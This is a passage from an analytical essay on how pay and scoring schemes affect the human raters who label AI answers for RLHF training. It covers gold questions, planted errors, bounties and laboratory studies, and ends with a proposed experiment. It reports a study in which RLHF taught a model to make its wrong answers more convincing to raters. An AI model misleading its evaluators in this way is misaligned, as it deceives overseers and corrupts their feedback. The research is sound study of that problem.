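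An expert can expose the habit only by looking things up. On the Munich pair, 30 percent of careful raters choose the plainer answer. If the expert always chooses it, *c* for this pair is 4 × (0.3 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 30 percent of the time, and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50 percent. The careful rater looks worse because care, in this model, means judging as people generally do, with no separate term for checking a fact that most people would overlook.

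### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by the same four researchers and Zhongze Cai, proposes a cheap way to find gold questions. An existing reward model scores both answers in every pair, and the company picks the pairs with the largest score gaps, where the model's prediction of which answer people prefer is most certain. Human experts can then remove unsuitable pairs.

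According to the paper, a good gold question needs a clear answer, because a rater's choice between two equally good histories of the bed (one of its examples) doesn't show whether the rater was careful. The question also has to look like ordinary work, so that raters treat it the same way. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, since raters can learn to recognize a small set. To test the selection method, they compared a reward model's choices with existing labels in six datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched the labels more than 90 percent of the time on the 10 percent of pairs where its confidence was highest.

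They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair, meaning the one less likely to harm or offend. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic payment. All participants knew about the bonus and knew that the gold questions looked similar to the others.

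For 45 people, the two gold questions were ordinary pairs chosen by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select to get the bonus. Survey researchers often use instructions like this to check whether people are reading. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven pairs, depending on whether they passed both gold questions.

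| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate people from inaccurate ones somewhat better. On seven pairs, a difference of 11.1 points is about three-quarters of a question. But the experiment was too small to show that either type is better. Even if half of each group had passed, the 4.1-point advantage would have a standard error of about five points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

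The researchers also suggest that the ordinary-looking questions influenced behavior more strongly. The table can't show this, because a larger difference between those who passed and those who failed may only mean that the questions sorted people better. Testing whether the questions made people more careful would require comparing the two groups' average accuracy, including all 45 people in each. Everyone could also earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't test whether offering a bonus helps.

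The instructed questions may also have confused some people. The researchers chose the required answer at random, so it could be the more harmful one. In one case, the prompt asked how to make an ex feel bad on social media. The task was to pick the safer answer, but the added sentence told people to select the one that explained how to do it.

### Why certainty leaves out subtle errors

The experiment's seven ordinary pairs all had fairly clear answers, because the researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 90 percent. For the two gold questions, the probability was above 99.99 percent. A model trained on every rater's label for pairs like the Munich one would give the faulty answer a probability of only 70 percent, so this selection method would exclude the Munich pair and keep easier ones.

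The paper doesn't test this, but the method probably selects few subtle errors in general. A reward model's prediction about a pair is confident when the features it has learned all favor the same answer, for example when one response refuses to help a bully and the other gives him advice. The prediction might also be confident for factual errors that raters reliably catch, but a developer has little need to test for those. If raters usually miss an error, the prediction is either uncertain or confidently wrong. Unless an expert looks up the fact, a confidently wrong prediction puts the faulty answer into the answer key, and careful raters fail the question.

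*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes another method, which needs no answer key. People see two answers, one from a model known to be stronger than the other, and a preference for the stronger model's answers is treated as a sign of a good rater. The method is meant for ordinary chatbot users, whom nobody has vetted. A rater who never checks facts would probably do well on it, because stronger models also tend to write better. When the stronger model gets a fact wrong, the method counts against a rater who notices and prefers the other answer.

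### Planting errors

A vendor can instead make gold questions out of subtle errors. An expert takes a well-written, correct answer, changes one fact, such as Berlin to Munich, and pairs the altered answer with a plainer one that has the right city. A second expert confirms that the change is a real error and that it makes the plainer answer the better one. A rater who always picks the polished answer gets every one of these questions wrong.

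Suppose a rater who checks facts catches 80 percent of planted errors and one who only reads catches 30 percent. A test of seven planted errors with a pass mark of five is enough to tell them apart, since the first rater would pass 85 percent of the time and the second 3 percent. This is a much coarser distinction than the one that required 850 expert audits. The vendor would need about 120 planted errors to distinguish a rater who checks every pair from one who checks 80 percent of them.

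If each question takes 15 minutes of expert time at a hypothetical $60 an hour, seven questions cost $105 and 120 cost $1,800. The vendor can reuse the questions, so with 100 raters the larger set costs $18 per rater, plus what the vendor pays raters for answering. The vendor has to replace the questions once raters start to recognize or share them. A planted error also yields a useful training record, unlike a repeated pair, because the developer knows which answer is better.

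Ho and colleagues' planted spelling mistakes and Scale AI's gold questions in which the longest option is wrong both support the idea. But an expert's planted errors may not resemble those that language models make. Changing the name of a city is easy, while a convincing flaw in a long legal argument is hard to write and hard for a second expert to confirm. One way around this is to collect mistakes that models made and reviewers initially missed.

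Raters may also use AI models to find the planted errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that paying people for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive as AI improves, because people can accept the AI model's suggestion. Suppose an AI model alone gets 80 percent of gold questions right and a seven-minute check by the rater raises this to 98 percent. If every pair were a gold question, a bonus of about $12 for each right answer would cover the $2.10 that the check costs a piece-rate rater. If the AI model alone got 95 percent right, the bonus would have to be $70. If only one pair in twenty were a gold question, the rater would still have to check all twenty, so the bonuses would rise to about $230 and $1,400.

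The vendor can reduce this problem by testing each planted error on the leading AI models and keeping only the errors the models miss. Hourly pay also helps, because raters then lose no money by checking.

### Paying for confirmed finds

A vendor could also pay raters a bounty for each error they report that an expert confirms. Raters would name the faulty sentence and give a source, separately from choosing the better answer. A rater who reported that the city was wrong would earn the bounty even if every other rater chose the Munich answer, so raters would have much less reason to keep quiet. This would avoid the complications of peer-prediction payments, because an expert would check each claim against the facts.

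The bounty has to be large to pay for the time spent checking. Suppose one pair in twenty contains a subtle error, and checking raises a rater's chance of finding it from 30 to 80 percent. Each check then finds an average of 0.025 more errors, so the bounty must be $84 to cover $2.10 of lost time. A rater who checks every pair would earn an average of $3.36 per pair in bounties. This exceeds $2.10 because the rater also collects the bounty for errors that a quick reading would have caught. The vendor could recover the difference by lowering the piece rate. On hourly pay, a much smaller bounty might be enough, since it only has to make checking more attractive than idling.

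Checking a claimed error is quicker than finding one. If a check takes three minutes at $60 an hour, it costs $3. If only one claim in four is right, checking costs $12 per confirmed error. The vendor would need to limit false claims, for example by refusing further claims from people who are usually wrong.

In Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, the performance bonus cost about 36 cents for each extra spelling mistake workers found. Getting raters to find factual errors would cost far more, because these errors are rarer and a rater usually has to look something up to catch one.

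A bounty could also shift raters' attention to trivial faults. They might search for misspellings and wrong dates, which are easy to prove, and neglect a misleading argument. The vendor would have to define which errors count, or pay more for serious ones. It should also make sure that the number of errors doesn't decide which answer is preferred. In NVIDIA's football example, the answer with two mistakes was still better than the answer with one.

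### Using written reasons

Many projects already ask raters to explain their choices, so an expert can look for reported errors in explanations the vendor has already paid for. Suppose three raters judge a pair with a subtle error and each has a 30 percent chance of catching it. At least one of them will catch it 66 percent of the time. If that rater mentions the error and an expert confirms it, the developer can record the right label for 66 of 100 such pairs, compared with 22 under majority voting. In the other 34, no rater noticed the error, so no explanation mentions it.

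The expert doesn't need to read every explanation. If an expert read the reasons for every disputed pair, about one pair in seven would involve an error, at the rate found in MultiPref. At $3 per pair, that is about $21 per error. Searching first for reasons that mention a specific fact would lower the cost but miss raters who noticed the mistake and described it vaguely.

This recovers labels, but it rewards the rater only if the vendor also corrects the rater's agreement score. The vendor could count a confirmed minority label as a match and the other raters' labels as mistakes. Raters who expect this have more reason to report an error and write down the evidence.

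### Appeals

A correction like that applies only to the disputes the vendor chooses to examine, so raters also need a way to appeal. For a rater who could earn $18 an hour, a ten-minute appeal costs $3 in lost earnings. If the vendor restored the label and paid $5 for each successful appeal, the payment would cover that cost on average for raters with at least a 60 percent chance of winning. Paying only for successful appeals would also discourage weak ones, since a rater with a 20 percent chance would lose $2 on average.

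A second reviewer should decide the appeal, using the rater's evidence. If this takes five minutes at $60 an hour, an appeal costs the vendor $5 to review and another $5 if it succeeds. The vendor learns from a successful appeal that a reviewer missed an error, and gets a real example for its gold questions.

Appeals can protect only raters who found an error and know that a reviewer rejected their label. Raters who see only a monthly average can't tell which label to contest. A rater who never looked up the city has no reason to appeal, because a reviewer who also missed the error will have accepted the label.

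## Do laboratory studies of raters reproduce these incentives?

Several research teams have tested raters on AI-written answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong, and counted the errors the raters missed. None of the studies below reports paying raters for agreeing with a reviewer or other raters, so they can't show whether such pay leads raters to keep quiet about errors they find.

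*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) ran two experiments in which people judged answers from an AI model that was right three times in four. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had online workers mark errors in texts by several models. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) had contractors at OpenAI look for flaws in summaries.

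| Study | Raters | Pay | Accuracy bonus | Agreement score | Consequence of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people on Prolific | Flat £18.16 | £6 if an AI model did better by copying the person's questioning | Not reported | Replacement of people who rushed or misunderstood the instructions |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 freelancers on Upwork | $17.50 a question | $15 per right answer, later recruits only | Not reported | Loss of the $15, later recruits only |
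| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 freelancers on Upwork | $1.50 a judgment | Another $1.50 if right | Not reported | Removal during training |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | 10 students | $1 to $9 a judgment | Part of the pay, which also depended on confidence | Not reported | Removal during training for carelessness or cheating |
| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific workers with perfect approval records | £0.30 or £0.60 a pair | Not reported | Measured, with no reported effect on pay | Possible rejection after a failed attention check |
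| Saunders and colleagues | OpenAI contractors | Hourly, rate not reported | Not reported | Occasional checks of agreement on rankings | Not reported |

Raters in three of the four studies were paid by the item, so laboratory pay can resemble a vendor's piece rate. However, most of these studies also limited how much raters could gain by hurrying, or paid them for being right.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

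In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5, then answered again. They were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterward, still below the model's 75 percent.

GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all. People reached the right answer on 72 of these (38 percent), but in 20 of those conversations the model switched to the right answer itself. The researchers credit 40 of the 72, or 21 percent of the 192 questions, to people who drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together what it told them.

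Half the participants knew about the £6 bonus, and knowing about it had no significant effect on their accuracy. This is weak evidence about accuracy bonuses, because a participant could answer all four questions correctly and earn nothing extra. Participants earned the bonus only if their way of questioning raised an AI model's accuracy on 72 other questions by at least 10 percentage points. Nobody reached that threshold, though one person came within a tenth of a point.

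In the second experiment, which was more like a job, the freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read a long answer by GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and recorded their screens. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written. The freelancers were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4's answers. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the whole answer more whenever they confirmed any part of it.

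The $15 bonus doesn't seem to have improved accuracy much. Among freelancers without the list, both the early recruits, who couldn't earn the bonus, and the later ones, who could, were right 74 percent of the time. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the instructions and didn't assign people to the two groups at random. The bonus also paid little for extra effort. A freelancer who spent another 20 minutes on a question and raised the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points would have gained $1.50 on average, or $4.50 an hour.

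Without the screen recordings and the 20-minute target, the same pay would have strongly rewarded hurrying. A freelancer who accepted each of GPT-4's answers after two minutes would have earned $17.50 for those two minutes and been right 75 percent of the time. Even the accuracy bonus wouldn't have penalized this, because freelancers would have averaged $11.25 a question in bonuses by copying GPT-4, compared with the roughly $11.10 they earned by doing the research.

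Agreement scoring could have put the best researchers at a disadvantage. Ten other people did the same task without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 percent, but one of them got 43 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 freelancers. GPT-4 got 36 right, so this person could have agreed with it on at most 41 questions, or 85 percent. A vendor that used GPT-4 as its reviewer would therefore have ranked this person below someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers.

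In an earlier, more encouraging study, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, a vendor can still improve its labels by hiring specialists who know things the model doesn't, but that advantage shrinks as models improve.

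### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues gave freelancers a text, a question about it with two possible answers, and an AI model's argument for one of the answers. The freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), too long to read properly in that time.

The researchers trained one version of the model on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. Before this training, people accepted 46.7 percent of the model's wrong answers. Afterward they accepted 70.2 percent, although the model was hardly more accurate. On the programming task, where students had ten minutes and could run the code, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

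When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the training signal was at fault. Labels that favor convincing errors can produce a model whose later errors are harder for raters to catch.

Under the study's pay scheme, a freelancer who noticed an error earned $1.50 more by reporting it. Suppose a vendor had instead paid the extra $1.50 for matching one other freelancer, and each caught errors independently. Before RLHF, the other freelancer would have rejected a wrong answer 53 percent of the time, so reporting the error would have paid about 10 cents more on average than staying silent. After RLHF, that rate would have fallen to 30 percent, and staying silent would have paid about 60 cents more. The same agreement rule can therefore reward raters for reporting errors early in a project but for staying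 silent later, once the model has learned to write more convincingly.

The freelancers' use of time is evidence that piece rates don't always make people hurry. Flipping a coin would have earned them an average of $2.25 in a few seconds, but they used the full three minutes and averaged about $2.40 before RLHF. They may have cared about doing the work well, or there may have been too few further items for hurrying to raise their earnings. The researchers had also removed 10 of the original 45 recruits during training, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model.

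Removing the time limit doesn't necessarily help. A 2024 study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in which AI models argued for an answer, had no time limit, according to Wen and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues report that stronger models in that study persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate when the models argued for the wrong answer half the time.

### A piece rate with no accuracy bonus

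The study by Hosking and colleagues comes closest to ordinary piece-rate work. Workers saw two responses to the same prompt, checked each for up to ten kinds of error, and earned 60 pence a pair. The instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. A worker who spent ten minutes on each pair would have earned £3.60 an hour.

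The researchers told the models to write some responses cautiously and others assertively, and they checked a sample themselves. The table shows what share of responses the workers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong.

| Style of response | Workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' rate was about a fifth of the researchers' for responses with no special instruction, and less than a tenth for assertive ones. The researchers warn that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, but the gap is large. If a response says confidently that the final was in Munich, a rater is probably less likely to look it up.

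Individual workers may have caught more errors than these figures suggest, because much of what they found could have been lost when Hosking and colleagues combined the verdicts. In the first experiment, the researchers collected four verdicts on each response, took the most common one and split ties, and they describe this experiment's setup as similar. If each worker independently caught 30 percent of the errors and never raised a false alarm, this method would record about 22 percent of them, close to the fifth in the table. For assertive responses, the same calculation gives each worker about an 18 percent chance of catching an error.

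The workers were attentive enough to notice when a response didn't match its prompt. In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced one response with a response to a different prompt, and workers rated the replacement lower than the other response more than 97 percent of the time. Agreement on factual errors was also good by the researchers' standard, even though the workers probably missed many of them.

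*Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowdworkers' judgments after several pilots. The workers could earn a bonus by passing an attention check meant to be simple and visible, but only 24 percent passed. A bonus evidently doesn't help much when people don't read carefully enough to notice the check. The paper concludes that crowdworkers aren't suited to judging long texts when the judgment may be subjective.

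### Contractors paid by the hour

The OpenAI contractors worked under conditions that should favor careful checking. They were paid by the hour, had no time limit, and could ask the researchers questions on Slack. They were told to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90 percent of the time.

Saunders and colleagues had some contractors write summaries with a well-hidden flaw. Others, who didn't know what the flaw was, looked for criticisms of the summaries. They found the flaw 27 percent of the time unaided and 45 percent of the time when they could also see criticisms written by an AI model. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

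The flaws were meant to be hard to find, so the 27 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the contractors found errors in general. But it shows that hourly pay and plenty of time don't guarantee detection. A reviewer from the same pool would also have missed nearly three flaws in four, and under blind agreement scoring would usually have disagreed with a rater who found one. On a piece rate, contractors would have had a reason to stop after the first obvious criticism, so they might have found fewer flaws.

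AI assistance can also lead people to conform. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, those who saw a model's suggested labels moved strongly toward them and became more confident, but didn't work faster. Unlike the OpenAI contractors, who saw possible faults to consider, these annotators saw a proposed verdict. Raters would probably catch more errors if vendors showed them specific claims to check instead of a suggested winner.

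### Which way the laboratory results err

Commercial raters could catch fewer errors than people in these studies. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question, so the results leave out the people who hurried most. Participants also knew that the model was sometimes wrong, and a quarter of its answers contained errors. Commercial raters may see errors less often and so look for them less.

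All these studies also used models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticize, so errors in current models' answers may also be harder to catch.

Commercial raters may know more about the subject than study participants do. Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that most participants knew little about, while a vendor can hire a surgeon to judge answers about surgery. Commercial raters may also have weeks of practice and comments from reviewers, while a study participant may finish in an hour. Studies also don't always impose the same time limits as commercial projects.

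Comparing two answers may also make errors easier to find. If one answer puts the final in Munich and the other in Berlin, the rater can see that at least one is wrong. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall. But workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues saw two responses side by side and still missed most factual errors. Two long responses may contain dozens of claims, and a false claim may appear in only one response.

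Many commercial raters also want to keep getting work, which can make them more careful or more inclined to conform, depending on how the vendor scores them. Laboratory studies that offer no further work leave out both effects.

These differences can cancel out. Suppose people in a study notice 40 percent of errors and report all of them. Trained commercial raters might notice 60 percent but report only two-thirds of those, and so submit the same share of correct labels. The study would correctly predict the quality of the commercial data but suggest the wrong remedy, because more training would help its participants, while the commercial raters need a reason to report the errors they already notice.

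Laboratory results are probably too optimistic about generalists who check facts on a piece rate, especially where the study paid for accuracy, but they may well be too pessimistic about specialists judging answers in their own field. The Prolific experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* compared gold questions with another kind of attention check, so it doesn't help decide whether laboratory results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

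### An experiment that would separate the effects

Researchers could test pay and scoring together by randomly assigning raters to six groups. Three groups would earn a piece rate and three an hourly wage. Within each set of three, one group would not be scored, one would be scored on gold questions, and one would be scored on agreement with a reviewer. All raters would compare answers from the same collection, in which an expert had planted subtle errors in some of the better-written answers.

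Each pair should have two versions, one with the planted error and one without, and each rater should see one of them at random. Some raters will choose the plainer answer simply because they like it, and the version without the error shows how often.

The researchers would first run a small trial to learn how long a comparison takes. If the average is six minutes, an hourly wage of $18 matches a piece rate of $1.80. A piece-rate rater who speeds up will earn more than $18 an hour. The researchers shouldn't correct for this, because it is the incentive they want to study. They also need enough pairs to keep every rater busy for the full ten-hour shift, or hurrying will gain piece-rate raters only free time.

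After the first shift, half the raters in every group would get a second one, worth about $180. It would go to the highest scorers in the four scored groups and be assigned by lottery in the two unscored groups. Every group would then have the same average amount of future work, but only scored raters could affect their chances of getting it.

Raters should know how the researchers calculate their scores. The gold questions should contain subtle errors about as hard as the planted ones but on different facts. The reviewers should work under normal commercial conditions, without seeing the rater's label or knowing where the planted errors are. If they knew where the errors were, the agreement score would just be another gold-question score.

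The software would record the time spent on each pair and any browser searches. To find out what raters noticed but didn't report, the researchers would hold a surprise interview after the second shift, when raters have no future work to protect. They would show raters some pairs on which they had chosen the faulty answer, and pay them for each error they could name without looking anything up. A rater might spot an error for the first time in the interview, so the researchers would mix in new pairs with similar errors. If raters name the error in 25 percent of the old pairs and 10 percent of the new ones, they probably noticed about 15 percent of the errors in the old pairs before the interview.

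If piece-rate raters notice fewer errors than hourly raters and spend less time per pair, piece rates probably make raters hurry. If raters scored by agreement notice as many errors as unscored raters but report fewer, they are conforming. If they notice fewer, they may have stopped looking for errors they don't expect to report. If gold questions close the gap between piece-rate and hourly raters, a vendor could keep its piece rate and improve its checks.

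### How many raters it needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 40 to 30 percent, using the usual 5 percent significance level. If every judgment were independent, each group would need

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.35 \times 0.65} + 0.84\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7}\right)^2}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 356$$

judgments of pairs with a planted error. But one rater's judgments aren't independent, because a rater who checks one pair is more likely to check the next. If each rater sees 20 planted errors and the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. That makes about 1,032 judgments, or 52 raters per group and 312 in all.

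Giving each rater more pairs would do little to reduce the number of raters needed. Even with 40 planted errors per rater, each group would still need 44 raters. The correlation has a larger effect on that number. The ten people who worked without GPT-4 in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues varied about as much as a correlation of 0.05 would imply, but they weren't under pressure to skip checks. If half the raters check nearly everything and catch 60 percent of errors, while the other half check almost nothing and catch 10 percent, the correlation is about 0.27, and each group needs about 110 raters. The small trial should therefore estimate the correlation as well as the working time.

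If one pair in five contains a planted error, a rater sees 20 errors in 100 pairs, which take ten hours at six minutes each. Wages for 312 raters would be about $56,000 for the first shift and $28,000 for the second, before the cost of reviewers, interviews and writing the errors. These wages are about a sixth of what Lambert gives as the price of a smaller labeling contract. Planting an error in only one pair in twenty would be more realistic, but it would quadruple the length and cost of the first shift.

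A rater who takes twelve minutes a pair sees only ten planted errors in a ten-hour shift. If everyone worked that slowly, each group would need 68 raters, so the researchers should recruit extra raters.

With 52 raters per group, the experiment could compare any two groups. By comparing all three piece-rate groups with all three hourly groups, it could also detect an overall pay effect of about six percentage points. It would need about twice as many raters in each group involved to test whether agreement scoring reduces detection by ten points more under a piece rate than under hourly pay.
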